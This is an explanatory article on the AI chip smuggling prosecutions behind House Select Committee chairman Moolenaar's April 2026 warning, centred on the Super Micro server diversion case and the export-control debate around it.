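# The AI Chip Smuggling Cases Behind Chairman Moolenaar's April 2026 Warning

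## What Moolenaar said and which cases he meant

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of advanced processors into China without the export license that US law requires. The processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, are used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The US government has restricted their sale to China on national security grounds since 2022, and an illegal trade has grown in response. On April 16, 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, opened a hearing by calling this smuggling "a pervasive threat" and pointing to smuggling rings that the Trump administration had disrupted over the previous year. He named one case, and the others can be identified with fair confidence from his committee's report of the same day.

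### Chips, servers and the rules on selling them

Most customers buy AI chips already built into servers, which typically hold four to eight chips and come from manufacturers such as Super Micro Computer, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Prosecutors have therefore used different units in smuggling cases, counting 400 chips in one, 750 servers in another and $160 million worth of goods in a third. The chips that recur in these cases are Nvidia's A100 (2020), H100 (2022), H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and B200 (part of the newer Blackwell generation).

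An exporter needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, to send the strongest of these chips to China. The Biden administration introduced the requirement in October 2022, with a performance threshold that covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed under the threshold because they had slower links between chips. BIS extended the requirement to those versions in October 2023 by measuring total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area instead. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, to keep its access to the market, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* in Tech Policy Press. Neither rule required a license to sell to a genuine local customer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, which helps explain why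 those countries appear so often on the shipping papers in smuggling cases.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 it imposed a license requirement on the H20, which stopped its sales. In May it withdrew a Biden rule from January that would have extended licensing to most of the world, and in July it let H20 sales resume. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring trafficking in H100s and H200s. The Wire China pointed out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s, the model the government was now allowing.

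A BIS rule of January 13, 2026 put the H200 decision into effect. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny applications to export the chip to China. Under the rule, it would judge them case by case, subject to volume caps, customer screening, controls on remote access and independent testing in the United States. Shipping an H200 to China without a license remained illegal. Moolenaar's committee, citing press reports, wrote in April that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licenses his agency had approved, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

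### Buying, renting and smuggling

A Chinese company that runs its models on Nvidia chips has not necessarily broken any law. It may have H20s, licensed H200s, or A800s and H800s bought before October 2023. It may also buy chips such as the L20 and L2, which fall just below the control thresholds, although sales of those have been modest.

A Chinese company may also rent chips in a data center in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. In its report of April 16, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China called the restrictions on such access "non-existent". The committee's main example, taken from press reports, is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which was getting access to about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The build-out cost more than $2.5 billion, roughly the sum at stake in the largest smuggling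 case on record, and did not require moving any chips into China. In June 2026 the administration did block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies located outside mainland China. That decision, which Moolenaar welcomed in a statement of June 2, 2026, concerns buying chips rather than renting them.

Smuggling covers only the chips that physically enter China without the license they need, but the committee's report sorts all of this conduct under "buy" and "steal", and uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense". The committee writes that some of the conduct is plainly unlawful, while some exploits gaps that existing law does not clearly reach. Smuggled chips are usually bought, often at full price, rather than stolen. The crime is shipping them without the license and using false papers to hide that.

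### The hearing

The hearing, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), took place in the Cannon House Office Building with three witnesses: Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. In his prepared text, which the committee published as *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), Moolenaar began by calling China's smuggling of advanced AI chips "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement". He then said that over the previous year the Trump administration had "disrupted multiple smuggling rings" that were trying to supply China with them. The news agency IANS reported the "pervasive threat" line from the hearing itself in *China chip smuggling threat alarms US panel* (2026).

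Moolenaar then discussed the only case he named. In March, the Justice Department had charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Moolenaar called it a "$2.5 billion chip smuggling case" that would be the largest export control violation in US history. He mistakenly said that Liaw and an alleged conspirator had used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto fake server boxes. The Justice Department, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this to another defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and an unnamed broker. Moolenaar also described the episode as fact, though he said "alleged" in the sentences around it.

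"Pervasive" gives no quantity, but later in the statement Moolenaar put the number of chips China had obtained illegally at between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand. He did not say whose estimates these were. Most of the rest of the statement was about Chinese purchases of chipmaking machines, the weakness of China's own chips, and distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of someone else's. The questioning was equally broad. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked whether distillation was the most significant threat. Chan replied that it was a major issue but that access to computing power was "up there", according to the committee Democrats' account, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026).

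The parties held similar positions on smuggling. André Carson, who gave the Democratic opening statement, also cited the March indictments and called for firm enforcement, according to the *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* from his office. He disagreed with the administration's immigration and research policies, which he thought were putting the American lead at risk.

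The day after the Super Micro charges, Axios reported in *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) that chip companies had repeatedly denied that smuggling was happening and that the White House had played it down. Nvidia told the outlet that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". Moolenaar had legislation to promote. In May 2025 he had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of verifying where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges, and Bloomberg Government wrote in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. Moolenaar therefore chose his words as an advocate and named the biggest case available, though that doesn't make his claim wrong.

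### Identifying the other cases

Moolenaar never listed the "multiple smuggling rings", so any list is an inference. Based on his wording, each case must involve AI chips bound for China and a ring that US authorities broke up between roughly April 2025 and April 2026. Four cases besides Super Micro fit that description.

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company, with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips without a license (Justice Department, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). The second case, in November, involved Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real estate transaction. It served as a front for buying and exporting Nvidia chips, according to *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Operation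 Gatekeeper, the ring announced on the day of Trump's H200 decision, centered on a Houston businessman (Justice Department, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). The fourth case, from late March 2026, concerns attempts to order servers in the names of companies in Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

The strongest support for this list is the committee's own report. Under the finding that China uses "sophisticated smuggling networks", the House Select Committee on China describes six recent cases: Super Micro, these four, and a Singaporean investigation of February 2025. In that investigation, police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over servers that had allegedly gone to China. The Singaporean case does not fit Moolenaar's description because it happened fourteen months before the hearing and the Trump administration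 did not bring it.

*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) covers only some of the same cases. Its "recent case record" consists of Janford, Gatekeeper, Super Micro and the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing trade secrets, a case that involved no smuggled chips. It omits ALX and the Thailand orders. Two people preparing for the same hearing could evidently draw up different lists, so Moolenaar may have had fewer than five cases in mind, or one that his staff left out of the report.

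Moolenaar commented directly on the Janford case. In a House Select Committee on China statement of November 20, 2025, the day the department announced the case, he called it "the latest example" of China flouting export controls and used it to argue for his bill. Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn quoted the phrase in Bloomberg's *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China*. He referred to three indicted Chinese nationals, but prosecutors had charged four men, two of them US citizens.

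The five cases, with the steps that prosecutors or the press had reported before the hearing, are these:

| Case | Announced | Federal court | Defendants | Reported steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 5, 2025 | Central District of California | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | Complaint; two arrests; no pleas at the first appearance |
| Janford Realtor | November 20, 2025 | Middle District of Florida | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Indictment; four arrests |
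| Operation Gatekeeper | December 8, 2025 | Southern District of Texas | Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global; Benlin Yuan; Fanyue Gong | Guilty pleas from Hsu and Hao Global; charges against Yuan and Gong, who pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro | March 19, 2026 | Southern District of New York | Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun | Indictment; arrests of Liaw and Sun; Chang a fugitive |
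| Thailand orders | March 25, 2026 | Northern District of Georgia | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | Complaints; arrest of Zheng; surrender of Kelly and English |

The figures do not support the committee's claim that violations are "growing larger, more sophisticated, and more brazen with each successive case". Prosecutors put the ALX exports at tens of millions of dollars. Janford, the next case, involved $3.89 million in payments from China. Gatekeeper involved at least $160 million in chips and Super Micro $2.5 billion in server purchases, but the main order in the last case announced was about $170 million and was never completed. These sums also measure different things, so even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret.

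The announcement dates are also a poor guide to when the conduct took place. The alleged ALX exports began in October 2022. The Thailand orders date from October 2023 and April 2024, which makes the newest case in the table one of the older schemes. The five enforcement announcements came in under eight months.

### From complaint to conviction

These cases stood at different legal stages in April 2026, and the stage determines how much weight their facts can carry.

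A criminal complaint is usually the quickest way to start a prosecution. An investigator swears to a written account of the evidence, and a judge who finds probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed a crime) can order an arrest. The ALX and Thailand cases began this way. To take a serious federal charge to trial, prosecutors then normally need an indictment from a grand jury. This panel of citizens hears the prosecution's evidence without a defense case, and it too decides only whether there is probable cause. A court can keep an indictment secret until the police are ready to make arrests. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) lists the Super Micro indictment as case 1:26-cr-00100-ER. The indictment dates from March 17, and the court unsealed it on March 19, the day of the arrests.

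Both documents contain allegations. Prosecutors may have messages, bank records and surveillance footage to support them, and have quoted such material in several of these cases, but the defense has not yet had a chance to challenge it. The law presumes every defendant innocent at this stage.

The defendant then enters a plea. Someone who pleads guilty admits to the crime and is convicted without a trial once a judge accepts the plea. That makes Hsu's plea of October 10, 2025 much firmer evidence than anything else in the table, but it binds only Hsu and his company. Yuan and Gong, whom prosecutors charged in connection with the same scheme, deny the accusations, and Hsu's admission does not settle whether they are guilty. A defendant who pleads not guilty can go to trial, where a jury convicts only if all its members find the charge proven beyond a reasonable doubt. By January 2026, a jury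 had found the Google engineer in Alperovitch's list guilty on fourteen counts. A judge decides the sentence after a conviction, and the twenty-year terms in the Justice Department's announcements are legal maximums.

Four of the five cases include a charge of conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, which prosecutors can prove without showing that any chip reached China. The Thailand case depends on this, since neither order went through. In Hsu's case, the Justice Department says he and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of chips. The Washington Times (2025) counted the attempts as deliveries, reporting that about $160 million worth of chips were smuggled.

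Besides criminal prosecution, the government can use civil cases, in which BIS can fine a company or take away its right to export. Alperovitch urged Congress to strengthen these penalties because they require less evidence and a lower standard of proof. A search for criminal charges alone will miss any violation the government handles as a civil case.

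## Three readings of the cases

Moolenaar sees the five cases as the visible part of a much larger trade, as do other members of Congress and analysts at FDD. Nvidia long denied that such a trade existed. It now accepts that it does, but says it did not knowingly sell to anyone involved. Other critics worry less about smuggled chips than about the ones Chinese companies buy or rent lawfully, though few of them dismiss smuggling entirely.

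### The visible part of a larger trade

Jack Burnham, a China analyst at FDD, argued that the smuggling trade is larger than the cases show in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an op-ed written after prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks. His argument rests mostly on incentives. Chinese companies want stronger chips than their own industry can supply, which makes smuggling profitable, and the US government spends little on stopping it. It spent $122 million enforcing export controls in 2025, while the Super Micro case alone involved an estimated $2.5 billion. Burnham also points to a gap in the law. The controls apply when chips leave the country, so a Chinese company can legally buy them inside the United States, and prosecutors have to build their cases on what happens afterwards.

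The shortage he describes is real. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to FDD, estimated that Huawei shipped about 800,000 of its Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip, in 2025, while Nvidia shipped roughly five million of its stronger Blackwell chips. The House Select Committee on China cites US officials who thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. But a strong motive to smuggle doesn't show how much smuggling takes place, and the $122 million covers controls on all goods, not only chips.

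Members of Congress have relied more on reports of smuggled chips in China. On February 24, 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, responded to news that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he calls this "only one of many" such stories and cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months. According to Moolenaar's committee, a senior administration official confirmed to Reuters that DeepSeek had used the chips and said they were at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The committee does not connect them to any of the smuggling cases it lists. They may have come through a ring that nobody has caught, or through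 a known one whose customers prosecutors have not named.

Huizenga's best example of a missed violation is from 2024, when, he said, Huawei obtained enough components from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, for the equivalent of 1.5 million of its best AI chips. The US government found out only because a tech blog discovered it and told BIS. TSMC had made the parts to order for another Chinese company, which passed them to Huawei. This differs from rerouting finished Nvidia servers, but it shows that the authorities can miss a very large violation.

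People who hold this view also draw opposite lessons from the same events. Moolenaar has credited Trump's export controls with "forcing China into increasingly desperate illicit procurement", according to the House Select Committee on China, while his committee's April report treats the growing number of thefts as a sign that deterrence is failing. Both could be true, since controls that block lawful sales will drive some buyers to smugglers. But no number of cases could count against the claim if people read many cases as proof of a large trade and few as proof of poor detection, so it needs support from evidence other than the prosecutions.

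### Deceived companies

Companies that sold the chips can point to the charges in their defense, because much of the alleged conduct consisted of lying to sellers. According to the committee's summary of the indictment, the Super Micro defendants used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive compliance auditors, which suggests that the company had some checks in place. In FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), Burnham noted that the indictment does not name Super Micro and called the case a "major success" for law enforcement, though he also accused the industry of failing to police itself. The Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper.

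This defense has two problems. First, the accused in the largest case include Super Micro's co-founder and the general manager of its Taiwan office, so it is unclear who in the company was deceiving whom. Second, the checks may be weak because companies have little reason to strengthen them. The committee argues that exporters vet their customers too little because they know the law tightly caps civil penalties. In Gatekeeper, too, seizures totaled $50 million, while the ring exported or tried to export at least $160 million in chips.

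Nvidia's account has changed a good deal. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the company dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales". In March 2026 it told Axios that enforcement was "rigorous and effective", which fits poorly with its earlier claim that there was no smuggling to enforce against.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never publicly acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Huang also told the senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips were possibly being smuggled into China.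 Chris McGuire works on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

Huang did not accept that Nvidia was at fault. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) previewed his main defense, that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them. At the hearing he said repeatedly that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said the company was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Bell (2026), in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, quotes him as saying of his past denials, "I made statements that were truthful".

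That could be right if he learned of the smuggling after he denied it, or if by "evidence" he meant proof. But he also testified that he had known since 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, was diverting chips, which is hard to reconcile with a flat denial in 2025. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the public (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her colleague Catherine Cortez Masto told him she could not tell whether it was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence", NPR reported. McGuire sees at minimum "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and leaves it to investigators to establish what the company knew.

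Since Huang's testimony, the two sides have agreed that smuggling happens, but they still disagree about how much there is and who should have stopped it. McGuire thought the hearings' most important purpose was to find out how many chips had been diverted, and Huang "could not, or would not" provide that information.

### Chips obtained lawfully

Few people at the April hearing argued outright that lawful access matters more than smuggling. Alperovitch (2026) came closest. He wanted the government to grant no licenses for advanced AI chips to China, and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities so that Chinese firms could not train models on chips abroad. He wrote that the United States has a chokepoint, but "in some cases, we are actively undermining it". However, he was just as keen to stop smuggling.

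Chan (2026) was more skeptical of export controls in general. In his written testimony, he attributed the strong performance of Chinese labs to a likely mix of more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas computing power, distillation and other factors, without ranking them. He thought the controls had slowed China in the near term but could speed up its own chip development later, and that the United States should put most of its effort into strengthening AI at home. At the hearing, he said the controls had "bought us some time", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby group for domestic producers.

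Mahmood (2026) gives smuggling the least attention of the three. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* is mostly about distillation and the theft of trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it mentions chip diversion only in passing. That supports the idea that smuggling is one problem among several, but the problems he puts ahead of it are mostly illicit too.

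The Democrats on the committee did not make lawful sales their main theme either. Besides Khanna's questions on distillation, members asked about cyberattacks, manufacturing jobs and chip packaging, according to the account of the hearing from the House Select Committee on China Democrats. Khanna had moved toward allowing such sales in February, when he said he was open to selling China older chips once the United States had a lead of two or three years, according to New India Abroad's *Ro Khanna open to Nvidia H200 sales*. He did not endorse the H200 decision. Opinion did not follow party lines, since his Democratic predecessor on the committee had co-sponsored a bill to block the H200 sales and Moolenaar, a Republican, had criticized them. Warren was closer to this reading in December, when she asked why the government had let Huang put security at risk for profit.

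The firmest statements came from people who also take smuggling seriously. In January testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, FDD (2026) compared licensing the H200 to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. Moolenaar's committee listed lawful chip purchases and cloud access as separate findings, ahead of smuggling. It quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

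Licensed sales were the weaker half of this argument, at least at first. In 2026, a senator pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about intelligence that top-quality chips were going to China. Lutnick replied, "They have not bought any as of today," according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*. Kessler's remark to Congress in July suggests little had changed by then.

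The case is much stronger for rented chips. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia already fall within the range Moolenaar gave for all smuggled chips, while the Janford case involved 400 A100s, an older chip. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba, another large Chinese technology company, was training its latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. AFP's *Malaysia verifying report of Chinese firm bypassing US tech curbs* (2025) says that in June 2025 Malaysia was checking a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who had flown in with hard drives full of data. The engineers reportedly planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, which would give China the models without importing the chips.

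Some of this became unlawful on November 16, 2026, when, as McGuire describes, the administration prohibited China from renting large quantities of AI chips that it was not allowed to buy. The same rules require a license to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules make it harder to treat renting and smuggling as separate subjects. Moolenaar's committee says Chinese buyers turn to smuggling when they cannot get enough computing power lawfully. If that is right, restricting rentals could increase demand for smuggled chips.

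### The Chinese government's position

The Chinese government objects to the controls themselves, which leaves open whether anyone broke them. When the United States introduced the controls in October 2022, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance.

Beijing has approved purchases of American H200 chips by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to press reports cited by Moolenaar's committee, but it has also pushed Chinese companies to use domestic components. Neither policy shows that the state organized or tolerated smuggling. When Moolenaar speaks of "China's smuggling", he does not distinguish among the government, the companies that want the chips and the brokers who move them.

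### Where the views part

How organized the schemes were depends partly on that distinction. Alperovitch thought the cases showed "a systemic, well-resourced effort". He counts more than $50 million in transfers from China in Gatekeeper alone, which gives his view some support because it suggests that buyers in China financed the schemes. But the payments would look much the same whether several buyers each hired their own broker or a single program coordinated the purchases.

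Alperovitch and Huang disagree less about the smuggling routes than it appears. Alperovitch points out that analysts and the Commerce Department had already flagged transshipment through Southeast Asia, and he blames poor enforcement for letting it continue. Huang claims that Nvidia cannot control where its chips go after a sale, which describes a similar weakness but places the responsibility elsewhere.

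The number of separate networks is also unclear. The five prosecutions could involve fewer than five independent rings, since some may share a supplier, a broker or a buyer. If they do, a few arrests might seriously damage the trade. But if small rings form on their own wherever there is a buyer, new ones will replace those that prosecutors break up.

The amount of smuggling that goes undetected is harder still to judge, because a run of new cases can come from more smuggling or more investigation. Huizenga said Trump had ordered stronger enforcement on his first day in office and that the Senate had agreed to increase the BIS budget by 23 percent, well below the 77 percent the House supported. Some increase in cases would be likely even if smuggling had stayed at the same level.

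Prosecutors can win in court without reducing the flow of smuggled chips. The Justice Department says it shut down the Gatekeeper network, while the committee says the rewards of smuggling are higher than ever. Both can be true if new rings take over the business. The price of smuggled chips inside China would be better evidence than arrests of whether prosecution reduces the flow, since it should rise if enforcement is making the chips scarcer and demand holds steady.

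## The Super Micro case

The Super Micro case is by far the largest of the five and the only one Moolenaar named. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the company arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a customer in Southeast Asia, as part of a scheme to get them to China. One of the three defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder denies the charges and is due to stand trial in March 2027, so most of the account below is still allegation.

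### The defendants and the route

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen, founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. He left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). He was also senior vice president of business development when prosecutors charged him. Prosecutors say Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in the Taiwan office, while the company's statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), calls him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Chang and Sun are citizens of Taiwan.

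Prosecutors describe the route in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm working for Company-1 then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license to send them there.

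Every step before the last could look like ordinary business. Since a sale to a genuine user in Southeast Asia needed no license, the scheme depended on making Company-1 look like the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false documents and messages for that purpose. They first had to convince Super Micro's own staff, who had to approve each allocation of servers.

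The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report on the indictment. By the last quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year, Company-1 was its eleventh most profitable customer and brought in about $99.7 million, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Gerut gives the same sum for the whole fiscal year. Either way, most of the $2.5 billion in purchases must have come later.

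Prosecutors quote several text messages about a deadline. In January 2025 the US government announced new export restrictions starting on May 13. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Liaw wrote to an executive at Company-1, and a few days later he promised to ship an order of 512 B200s by February. Gerut attributes the restrictions to the Trump administration, but the dates fit the Biden rule that Trump's officials withdrew that May. That rule would also have required a license for sales to much of Southeast Asia, closing the first and easiest part of the route.

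Other messages suggest that people in the scheme knew the risk. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August one of the brokers sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about new chip-smuggling arrests, possibly the ALX announcement of August 5. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis. Prosecutors chose these excerpts, and a jury may read them differently once the defense supplies the rest of the conversations.

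### Getting past Super Micro's compliance staff

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. When compliance staff asked questions, the defendants used encrypted apps to trade draft answers containing false information and pressed some of the staff to let shipments go, according to indictment passages quoted by CRN.

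In December 2024, after an inquiry from the Commerce Department, Nvidia asked its large distributors to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia to confirm that they still had their servers. Super Micro was one of those distributors, according to a shareholder lawsuit, City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which cites press reports from the time. Super Micro told reporters that it followed all US export rules and investigated any unlicensed re-export it learned of.

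Super Micro had begun an audit of Company-1 late that year. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor on Super Micro's staff to carry it out. If so, nobody needed to fake any servers for this audit.

### The dummy servers

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China by then, so the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun's plan for the operation included about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Gerut reports that during the inspection, Super Micro's compliance worker was away from the warehouse, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

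By itself, that reply could also have come from an executive pleased that a big customer had passed a genuine audit. Prosecutors will have to show that Liaw knew what was in the boxes.

In December 2025 BIS sent an inspector for a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker unpacking some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the replicas up again. Moolenaar later wrongly said that Liaw had used the hair dryer. During the visit, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

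The August audit was a poor test of whether physical inspections work. The replicas did not run, so plugging in a few of them would have uncovered the fraud. Counting boxes and comparing stickers with a list only shows that the stickers are there, and the auditor may not have done even that. Company-1 also controlled the warehouses and had enough warning to bring in a hundred people.

The December inspection may have gone better for the government. Prosecutors describe the staging as an "attempt to pass" it and do not say it succeeded. Three months later, they had an indictment and the camera footage. BIS may have been suspicious well before then. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, mentions a long gap between a BIS hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and when the charges became public.

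Timing is a more serious weakness that better inspectors would not fix. The shipments prosecutors describe in the most detail took place in April and May 2025, at least two months before the August audit. An honest audit that summer would have found empty warehouses and stopped later orders, but those servers would already have been in China. For the same reason, a clean audit of a customer in Southeast Asia is weak evidence that its chips are still there.

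### $2.5 billion and $510 million

According to the charges, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say the defendants diverted at least about $510 million worth of servers to China, in shipments between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often merge the two figures.

CRN wrote that the three men had allegedly shipped $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Taiwan and a second company. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said prosecutors had charged them with "conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion" worth of technology. That wording is easier to defend because the charge is conspiracy, but a reader could easily take the figure as the amount that arrived. Other Reuters reporters, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, gave the smaller sum for what went to China in those weeks.

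Prosecutors claim that more than $510 million worth of servers was diverted to China. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the indictment says that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying, and that "most of the servers it ordered" at the defendants' direction "were instead diverted to China". The passage gives no dollar amount or dates. Epoch AI takes it to mean that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers was diverted. That is a sensible reading, but "most" refers to the number of servers, and their prices vary a great deal, so more than half of the servers could account for less than half of the money.

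The two sums also cover different goods. All the servers in the $510 million figure were assembled in the United States, while prosecutors say only that "many" of those in the $2.5 billion figure were. The smaller figure may therefore leave out diverted servers that Super Micro built elsewhere, as well as any shipped in other months.

If the $510 million figure is right, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in purchases over two years went to China in roughly three weeks. That pace cannot have been typical, because it would have used up the full $2.5 billion in about four months, so extrapolating an annual total from it would be a mistake. The three weeks fall around May 13, the deadline Liaw had been texting about, and a rush to beat it would explain the volume.

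Prosecutors have been imprecise about the number of servers. In the Justice Department's national press release, an FBI official accuses the defendants of diverting "hundreds of servers". In the New York version, the same official says "significant quantities" instead. If there were fewer than a thousand servers, they would have had to average more than half a million dollars each to be worth $510 million. Servers in the Thailand case cost about $230,000 each, although they had older chips. "Hundreds" is therefore probably too low, and it is certainly hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas used in place of servers that had left.

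Prosecutors allege specific diversions worth at least $510 million. They also allege, without giving a dollar figure, that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. They have not yet had to prove either allegation to a jury.

### The largest violation in US history

Moolenaar said the case would be the "largest export control violation in U.S. history". That claim does not appear in either version of the Justice Department's press release. Whether it is true depends on which of the two sums one uses.

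The other recent cases that Gerut (2026) describes in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* are all smaller than the Super Micro case. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Even the $510 million in the Super Micro case is four times the value of those shipments. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred controlled technology to a Chinese university.

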